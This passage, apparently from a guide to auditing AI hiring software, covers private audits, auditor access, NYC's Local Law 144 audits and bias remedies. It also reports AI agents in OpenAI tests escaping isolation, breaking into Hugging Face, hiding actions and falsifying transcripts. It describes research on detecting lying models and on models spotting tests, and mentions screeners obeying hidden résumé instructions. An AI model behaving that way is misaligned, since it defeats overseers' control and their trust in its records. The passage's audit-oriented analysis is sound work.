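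Defenders of private auditing reply that the alternatives are worse. Governments may lack the staff and expertise to examine every system, and companies won't show confidential code to someone who hasn't signed a contract. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues add that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, many academics and journalists might not be able to afford to do them. They also worry that unpaid audits could exploit the people who do the work, especially graduate students.

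Auditors can be harsh about the company that pays them. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report in 2020 called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But nothing obliged Facebook to act on the report, and its chief operating officer said that it would not make every change the auditors wanted. Because the auditors were already candid, this audit needed a rule requiring Facebook to respond, not stricter rules on payment.

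The critics are right about audits in which the audited company picks the criteria, runs the tests and decides what to publish. But their evidence supports stricter audit terms more than it supports giving up on private auditors, and the German Marshall Fund itself argues for clearer standards.

### Why pymetrics could pass and still produce disparities

The pymetrics audit had better terms than most, so it is a good test of what a careful private audit can achieve. In summer 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined whether pymetrics built its models as it claimed. They had the source code and seven completed models. Pymetrics picked five of the models at random from recent work, and a sixth came from a client that had requested extensive changes. The auditors focused mostly on the seventh, which came with its full data.

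Before releasing a model, pymetrics required it to satisfy the four-fifths rule on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 people who had already played the company's games and stated their race and gender. The researchers confirmed that the code applied the rule correctly and that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They also fed the software manipulated data about a client's employees, but could not produce a biased model without the software flagging it.

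The researchers found that nothing in pymetrics' software stopped an employee from releasing a model without testing it. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the researchers considered reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to the limits they listed.

Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they analysed. Both conclusions can be true because an impact ratio depends on who applies. Suppose 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the reference group pass, a ratio of 0.90. The Black applicants for one job might play the games somewhat differently, so that only 38% of them pass. If the white rate stays at 50%, the ratio for that job is 0.76.

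Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues knew about this risk. They could not verify that the reference group resembled real applicants, since it contained only people who had volunteered their details while applying to earlier clients. They considered the risk acceptable because pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. But the contract excluded this retesting from the audit, so the auditors did not examine the main safeguard against the problem. The later findings raise doubts about how well the retesting worked, although they do not show that pymetrics skipped it.

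The small sample also limited the audit. Even if the auditors had checked real outcomes for seven randomly chosen positions, they would have had about a 46% chance of seeing no adverse impact against Black applicants, given the rate Bommasani and colleagues found.

The researchers disclosed all these limits, including that the audit excluded retesting. Employers that read the list in 2021 could have asked pymetrics for the retest results for their own jobs, but those that heard only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit would have had no reason to ask.

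## Giving the auditor enough access to reach a reliable conclusion

The access an auditor needs depends on the question, and more access to the software doesn't make up for missing records. The researchers who audited pymetrics had its source code, which let them check how the company built its models, but they would have needed the retest records to learn how those models treated real applicants.

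### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | What the auditor sees in the résumé screener | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black box") | The score or decision for each application the auditor submits | Does the name or hidden text change the result? | What happened to past applicants |
| Scores and probabilities ("grey box") | How likely the model was to give a different score | Was the decision close? | How the model arrived at those probabilities |
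| Model internals ("white box") | The values the model computes between input and output, and perhaps its weights | Does the model infer sex from a résumé without a name? | Whether the employer uses this model as it claims |
| Documents, logs and training data | Past decisions, versions, overrides, retests and the examples the model learned from | Did groups fare differently, and did anyone respond? | Whether the records are complete |

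The second row needs explaining because the screener's score out of 100 is itself an output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or number before it writes one. Suppose it gives an applicant 66, after assigning a probability of 55% to 66 and 40% to 72. If the cut-off is 70, an auditor who sees only the output will see a rejection and won't know that the same résumé might well pass on a second try.

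Weights are the learned numbers that define a model. An auditor who has them can run the model on a separate computer, but can't calculate the employer's selection rates without the logs.

### The dispute over output-only access

Adan and colleagues cite *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (Casper et al., 2024) for the point that an evaluator who sees only outputs can't rigorously examine many safety properties, however good the test design is. Others were less strict, holding that auditors need at least output access or that the access they need depends on the question.

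The evidence since then is mixed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. The paper also cites a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

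Auditors also need more than access. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that Adan and colleagues describe, requires that auditors can at least make open-ended queries, and ideally they would also have access to internals. The standard also requires that they have enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how the results are presented.

### Trading access against data and computing power

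Goyal and colleagues measured how far one resource can replace another. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how far into the audited model the probe had access, how many queries it got, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one. They trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and did the final test on 253 others.

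The second task was to detect falsified responses from 1,500 small classifiers. In half the cases, a simulated developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers picked a substitute input that resembled the original but produced the opposite decision with similar confidence.

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The models received instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe had to detect the lies without access to those instructions.

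The table shows the effect of increasing each resource. The second and third tasks are measured by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Task | More queries | Larger probe | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 4 to 10 percentage points, given a fairly large probe | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Error falls by 1 to 3 points |
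| Falsified responses | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internals and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 | The layer nearest the output adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs. If about half of each group passes, the estimated gap has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group and one point with 5,000 per group. An auditor who can send 10,000 applications through the screener therefore has little need to see its internals to measure a gap.

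An auditor who saw only decisions could do no better than guess which responses were falsified, no matter how many queries or how much computing power the probe had. The first internal layer, closest to the input, added information that later layers had lost. Deception was much easier to catch when the researchers didn't match the substitute's confidence to the original's. The model's raw score was then enough for nearly perfect detection.

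For detecting lies, access to a model's internals helped more than extra data. The probes averaged 0.92 with 100 examples and one internal layer, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internals. With both the extra examples and the internal layer, they averaged 0.98. But even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the probes hadn't been trained on. On one kind, in which models gave wrong answers to users who stated harmful intentions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. An auditor should therefore be wary of a vendor's claim that its lie detector works, unless the vendor tested it on the kind of lie at issue.

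The first two tasks differ greatly from auditing a résumé screener. The classifiers had only five input numbers, whereas a résumé has hundreds of words. In the fairness task, one of those numbers stated the group, which often has to be guessed from a résumé. The researchers also knew the right answers and had over a thousand similar models to train on, which no real auditor has. None of their access levels included weights or training data, and a different method might do better with the same resources. I trust the direction of the fairness result, which the arithmetic supports, more than any of the exact figures.

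### How a company can mislead its auditor

A company that wants to pass an audit can show the auditor a different model from the one it uses, hand over only selected records, or alter the responses. Goyal and colleagues cite several demonstrations that such manipulation works, including a 2019 paper on "stealthily biased sampling".

Selectively chosen records are the hardest to spot, because each one can be genuine. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women passed the screener, an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer gives the auditor 200 records for each sex, including 100 men and 90 women who passed. The ratio in those records is 0.90, and checking individual files will not reveal the problem. The auditor should instead draw a random sample directly from the live log and compare the log's totals with figures from a separate system, such as the number of rejection emails sent.

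A version fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, helps the auditor detect a substituted model. The auditor should compute fingerprints for the weights, instructions, parser and cut-off during the audit, and again on the live system. If the vendor computes them, it can report the old codes while running a new model.

Many vendors won't give an auditor direct access to the live system. The auditor can instead submit the same applications twice, once in the audit environment and once through the ordinary customer route. If 50% of 1,000 applications pass in the first and 40% in the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison can also expose altered responses without access to the system's internals. It works only if the vendor can't recognise the auditor's account and the applications look ordinary, since models can detect obvious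 tests.

Surprise retests can catch a company that behaves well only during the audit. If the company ran an unaudited version on one day in five, ten retests on randomly chosen days would have an 89% chance of including at least one of those days. The contract has to permit these retests without giving their dates.

### Why companies limit access, and what can be arranged

Companies have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary queries can help someone work out a model's design, extract its training data or train a copy. An employer's logs contain applicants' personal details, and leaked scoring rules would help applicants manipulate the screener.

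*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share at all. The public would get a redacted report, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full one. Companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

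For the résumé screener, the auditor could write a program that calculates selection rates, watch it run on the employer's computers, and take away only the totals. This protects applicants' files reasonably well, although totals for very small groups can still identify people.

The auditor's right to publish is harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because findings could reveal trade secrets. The chief executives of both companies had said they would welcome evaluators in-house. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements.

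### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger California's mandatory reporting rules for frontier developers. The only outside investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI had to agree to its terms.

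METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had added one of the questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned repairs.

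These limits matter because OpenAI states in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thought OpenAI's filters for hacking requests, which were off during the tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the investigators had no mandate to check this, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

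The Decoder lists what METR says a thorough investigation of this kind needs. The investigators received only part of it.

| What investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
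| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, as the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI's selection of transcripts shows why an auditor should ask how a company chose the records it supplied. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages that agents had posted on a shared message board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

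The records were not fully reliable, because the agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had more than 100. METR marked redactions in the text and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Marking redactions is good practice for any audit because readers can at least see where something is missing.

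METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI's openness. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't support a claim that OpenAI's safeguards or repairs are adequate.

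### Testing without permission

Outsiders who test a system uninvited avoid such terms but take on legal risk. Sending fictitious applications through an employer's website may break its terms of use. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

In the United States, one concern has been the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about researchers who planned to test hiring websites with fictitious profiles, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not in itself violate the act. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, so it gives less reassurance to someone testing for discrimination. Neither the ruling nor the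 policy stops a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

Longpre and colleagues therefore called in 2024 for a "safe harbour" to protect good-faith evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports a targeted version that applies only to auditors who follow established good practice and doesn't leave a gap in liability for harm.

An employer can offer outside researchers some protection now by publishing which systems they may test, which methods they may use, and how to report a problem. Its software vendor should do the same, because the employer's promise doesn't bind the vendor. Researchers should use invented personal details, send few enough applications that they don't crowd out real candidates, and withdraw promptly if an employer responds. They should get written permission before trying to extract data or bypass security controls, since a successful attempt could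 expose real applicants' files.

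## Reading a published audit: the record of New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish a summary of an independent bias audit. The law prescribes a few figures and leaves most other choices to employers and auditors. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of these audits, which show the effects of that approach and are useful practice for anyone who has to judge an audit report.

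### Which tools the law covers

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), covers software that uses statistics or AI to issue a score, classification or recommendation and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human.

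The law would cover the résumé screener with a cut-off of 70, because it rejects people without anyone opening the file. If a recruiter instead read every application and gave the score 30% of the weight and work experience 40%, the law would not cover the same software, even with the same biases. The employer decides which description fits, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

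### What the employer has to do

The audit must be no more than a year old. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each pairing of sex with one of those groups, which makes 23 ratios. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone in the data. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either.

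The audit data should normally come from real use of the tool. Several employers can pool their records, and an employer can rely on an audit of the pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use "test data", which means any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool.

The employer then posts a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must include the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants and the rates and ratios for each group, the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. An auditor can leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still report the group's size and rate.

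Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice names the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, and explains how to request another selection process if one is available. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in its rule that employers need not provide an alternative, although disability law may require an accommodation. Some legal summaries nevertheless describe the option to request another process as a right to opt out.

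The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does each failure to give notice.

### What an employer can leave out and still comply

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied as fully as one that publishes 1.0, although the first may be breaking other laws against discrimination. One of the city's worked examples, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes ratios of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, and the rule attaches no consequence to either.

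The required figures also omit age and disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have an audit that shows no disparities. The law doesn't cover security either, so a screener that follows instructions hidden in a résumé meets the requirements as long as an auditor has counted its results by race and sex.

Using the median for scoring tools can also miss a disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If 200 of the men but only 120 of the women reach the employer's cut-off of 70, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.60.

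### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance". Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided that their software was out of scope. Others may have sent their notices by email, or commissioned an audit and kept it private because of the legal risk.

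Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year, but publishing a disparity could help someone bring a discrimination claim that costs the employer far more. Employers with bad results therefore have the strongest reason not to publish, and the published audits probably make hiring software as a whole look better than it is.

In other early research, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in 2024. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's vague terms would let bad actors pick favourable data or comply in form only. The researchers attributed the law's narrow definition of a covered tool, and its omission of age and disability, partly to industry lobbying.

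### What 116 audits contained

The fullest study is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues. They spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Each audit covered one tool and one type of position, as far as the reports identified them. The reports came from 31 organisations and 11 auditors.

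The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law's scope, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies violate the law, but it does show how little of the market the public can see.

| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
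| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition makes impossible | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| No identifiable date of first use | 86% |

The 53% is compatible with the earlier and smaller collection of Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one. Some of the low ratios will also come from very small groups. In the city's "culture fit" example, the ratio of 0.33 compares 3 of 12 Asian women with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. If one more of the 12 women had succeeded, the ratio would be 0.44.

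All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. These figures justify a closer look at many of the tools, but they don't show that half of them discriminate unlawfully.

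### Scores from a random number generator

Three quarters of the reports used real applicants' records, and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the kind of data used in the remaining 9%.

Some audits used test data that could reveal nothing about the hiring software. In some, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores have no connection with race or sex, so with enough made-up applicants the ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

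When audits used real records, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, because employers can pool their records. An employer that contributed 200 applications to a pool of 50,000 would supply 0.4% of the data in its own audit. As the pymetrics records showed, pooled figures can look acceptable while many individual positions have large disparities.

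Pooling may also explain what Gerchick and colleagues call silent duplicates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from HireVue, an interview software company. These audits probably reported the same underlying analyses, but included no explanation of the overlap. In other duplicates, one report gave identical results for the same tool at different cut-offs. The researchers noticed duplicates only in audits by DCI Consulting Group. They did not establish the cause, and sharing an analysis can be legal. But a reader could mistake one set of results for four separate clean audits.

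### How much missing data could change

In several audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered those for whom it was recorded. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated bounds for the published ratios. The widest bounds assume that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question and was rejected. Under that assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

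The assumption is deliberately extreme, since the same unknown people cannot belong to every group at once. When the researchers instead spread the unknown people across groups in proportion to the known applicants, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 dropped to 28%. Both figures measure how many published ratios are too uncertain to rule out a disparity, not how many tools have one. Even 28% is high for documents that employers present as evidence of fairness.

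The city's main worked example has this weakness too. In it, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. The example also mentions 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.51. If only 38 were, matching the Black share of known applicants, it would be 0.77, still below four-fifths.

### What the city did about it

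The department that enforces the law did not want to regulate AI. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to develop that expertise. Mayuga said the agency had received few complaints and would continue an "education-first approach".

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

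Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. They write for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect strict enforcement. Researchers had already found all 32 companies publishing audits, so the exercise did not cover employers that had published nothing.

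The lack of complaints was also weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report violations, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would know that software had scored them, especially if the employer had not given the required notice.

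The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better complaint handling, stronger reviews of published audits and monitoring of the annual deadline. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more, because better complaint handling does little about violations that nobody can see.

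The department's leadership changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly the head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the AI strategy Levine set out in the autumn emphasises enforcing existing laws.

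There is little sign so far that this has affected Local Law 144. In August 2026, the city's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained how to file a complaint but reported no enforcement results and no change to the 2023 rule. That month, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said that enforcement could tighten if the department acted on the review. Employers would be unwise to rely on continued inaction, because the department now has the staff and a list of potential violations.

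### What the law achieved anyway

Before Local Law 144, an outsider who wanted selection rates from a commercial hiring tool usually had to rely on the vendor's goodwill or a lawsuit. Under the law, dozens of tables of results have appeared on public websites, many broken down by race and sex together. Gerchick and colleagues have compiled these into an open dataset. Most of what critics know about weak audits comes from documents made public because of the law.

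The law also created paying customers for a new kind of auditor and gave applicants and their lawyers some figures to start from. It expressly preserves applicants' right to sue. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. Later legislators have learned from it, though not always as its supporters hoped. The Washington Legal Foundation describes Connecticut's SB 5 as derived from laws such as New York's. But SB 5, whose framework for hiring tools takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits and merely allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing.

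Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers can't find out while employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Much of this is fixable. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, including a public register that employers must use before deploying a tool, permanent copies of old audits, a standard format, wider coverage of protected groups and clear penalties for missing reports. A register would help most, because a missing entry is much easier to investigate than a missing web page.

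### How to read an audit summary

A reader should first save a copy of the audit, because employers and auditors have replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared while Gerchick and colleagues were checking it.

The reader should next establish what the figures describe. The summary should identify the tool and its version, the job, the dates of the data and whose applicants they were. If the data are made up, the reader can stop there unless the auditor explains convincingly why they resemble real applications. If the data are pooled, the reader should check how many records came from this employer and this job. Once these points are settled, the reader can check whether the auditor measured the real decision, at the employer's own cut-off, or just the share of people who scored above the median.

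The next step is to check the arithmetic, which takes only a few minutes. Dividing the number selected by the number of applicants should reproduce each group's rate, but Gerchick and colleagues found audits where it did not. The group with the highest rate should have a ratio of 1. If any ratio is higher, the auditor has compared everyone with the wrong group. For example, if the highest rate is 50% but the auditor compares everyone with a group at 40%, a third group at 36% appears to have a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.72.

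Subgroups should also add up to their totals, but in the city's main worked example they don't. The race table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, a ratio of 0.97. The table that divides them by sex lists only 395, with 172 selected, which would make the ratio about 0.84. Thirteen people of unknown sex could account for the missing applicants but not for the 32 missing selections. The example is fictional, but the same error in a real audit would hide most of a disparity.

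The reader should then recalculate the lowest ratios with the unknown applicants included, first under the widest assumption and then under the milder one. A ratio that stays above 0.8 under both is fairly robust. If it falls below 0.8 only under the widest assumption, the reader should ask for the selection rate among people whose group is unknown, which narrows the range of possible ratios. For small groups, the reader should also check, as usual, whether the result could be due to chance.

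The law's list of requirements is a poor guide to which gaps make an audit report useless and which are minor.

| Problem | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
| No source for the data, or invented scores | Defeats it, because the figures may have nothing to do with real applicants |
| No applicant numbers for each group | Defeats it, because nobody can check the rates or rule out chance |
| No count of people whose group is unknown, or a very large one | Defeats any claim that there is no disparity |
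| Pooled data without this employer's share | Defeats any claim about this employer |
| No job or cut-off | Usually defeats it, because both can change the ratio |
| No name for the auditor | Serious, because nobody can check the auditor's independence |
| Wrong comparison group | Minor if the numbers are there to recalculate |
| A group under 2% left out | Minor for other groups, but leaves that group's treatment unknown |
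| No date of first use | Minor, although it breaches the law |

The date of first use was missing from 86% of audits, but this hardly affects what the figures mean. The job title was missing from 62%. The law does not require it, but without it a warehouse applicant can't tell whether the audit covered warehouse jobs.

A reader should leave words such as "passed" or "bias-free" until last. One auditor declared that tools had passed its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit gave no applicant numbers. A clean result on race and sex doesn't show anything about age, disability or hidden instructions, so a buyer who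 cares about those has to ask for separate tests.

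## Correcting unequal outcomes

An audit can establish that women pass a résumé screener at 0.7 times the rate of men and still not show what the employer should change. The cause may be the outcome the model learned to predict, the data it learned from, an input that stands in for sex, the cut-off score, or the way recruiters use the results. Addressing the wrong cause can improve the published ratio but leave much of the harm.

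### Finding the cause

The employer should first compare selection rates before and after each step. If men and women pass the software at similar rates but the recruiter invites fewer women, retraining the model won't help. If the gap arises in the software, the employer should next test other cut-offs and check the inputs and training data.

To test an input, the developer can train one version of the model with it and one without, then compare the gap and the accuracy. But if the predicted outcome itself correlates with a protected characteristic, a retrained model will tend to reproduce the gap from the remaining inputs, as Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Using census and reoffending data, Barach corrected the decisions that protected characteristics and their known proxies had changed. This raised the impact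 ratio substantially, but not to parity, because the "merit" inputs, such as education and weekly hours, also carried information about the group.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | The model accurately copies past decisions that were themselves skewed | Predict something closer to the real aim | New outcomes take time to collect |
| Too little data on a group | More mistakes of every kind for that group | Collect more examples, or inputs that work for that group | Expense, and more sensitive data to protect |
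| Stand-in input | The gap shrinks when the input is gone | Remove or replace it | Lower accuracy if the input matters for the job |
| Cut-off | The gap is much smaller at a nearby score | Move the cut-off for everyone | More applications to read |
| Staff | The gap appears after the software has finished | Change what reviewers see and how they decide | Time and training |

### Changing what the model learns

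A model trained to predict which applicants managers invited in the past will learn the managers' prejudices along with their judgement. Weerts gives a similar example from healthcare, in which an algorithm used the cost of people's care to measure how much care they needed. The remedy there is to predict more direct indicators of health. An employer could likewise replace "was invited" with the result of a marked work sample. Changing the predicted outcome is usually the best remedy when the old one was a poor measure, but the employer may have to collect a year of new results before it can train a model.

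Reweighting keeps the old outcomes and changes how much each example counts. Suppose managers hired 60 of the 100 men in the training data and 30 of the 100 women, for an overall hiring rate of 45%. The developer gives each hired woman a weight of 45/30, or 1.5, and each rejected woman 55/70, or about 0.79. Hired men get 0.75 and rejected men about 1.38. Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 45%, so the model no longer learns that being a woman goes with rejection.

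The weights cannot show which women managers wrongly rejected. They only give more influence to the women who were hired anyway, who may be the ones who most resembled the men.

Another method adds a penalty for unequal results during training:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the gap but allows more prediction errors. Weerts's main objection is that some ways of closing a gap don't help the people the model disadvantaged. For example, if the screener wrongly rejects 30% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men, it can equalise the error rates by wrongly rejecting 30% of suitable men too. The developer should therefore check each group's results as well as the difference between them.

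Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. None used these "debiasing" methods, and several had reservations about them. Fourteen interviews can't show how common the methods are elsewhere, but the objection is sound, because the same gap in error rates can result from too little data, bad labels or a real difference between the groups, and the penalty is the same whichever the cause.

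### Moving the cut-off for everyone

Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women score at least 70, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. If the employer lowers the cut-off from 70 to 60, 500 men and 425 women pass, and the ratio rises to 0.85. This doesn't require a new model, but the recruiter has to read 925 applications instead of 510.

Changing the cut-off also does nothing for women if the recruiter still interviews the ten highest scorers. It helps only if the recruiter assesses everyone above the new cut-off afresh. An employer that can't afford to assess them all could choose at random among applicants whose scores are too close to distinguish reliably.

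### Why employers can't simply use two cut-offs

It would be technically easy to keep the men's cut-off at 70 and lower the women's until the selection rates match. Weerts notes that standard software can find the pair of cut-offs that loses the least accuracy while keeping the gap between the rates within a chosen limit.

Setting different cut-off scores for different groups is generally unlawful in US hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to public employment offices that had ranked applicants against others of their own race. A score from an AI screening tool very probably counts as the result of such a test. Even without this provision, rejecting a man who scored 66 and advancing a woman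 with the same score because of their sex would be disparate treatment.

Dutch law also generally forbids direct distinctions of this kind, but it makes an exception for proportionate measures that favour women or ethnic minorities to reduce an actual disadvantage. An international employer therefore can't assume that a correction designed for one country is lawful in another.

The legal status of reweighting and training penalties is less settled. Both methods use group membership while building the model, but the finished model applies one rule to every applicant. This makes them easier to defend than separate cut-offs for each group, though the Office of Legal Counsel's view of race-conscious corrections, described earlier, adds some risk in the United States.

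### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

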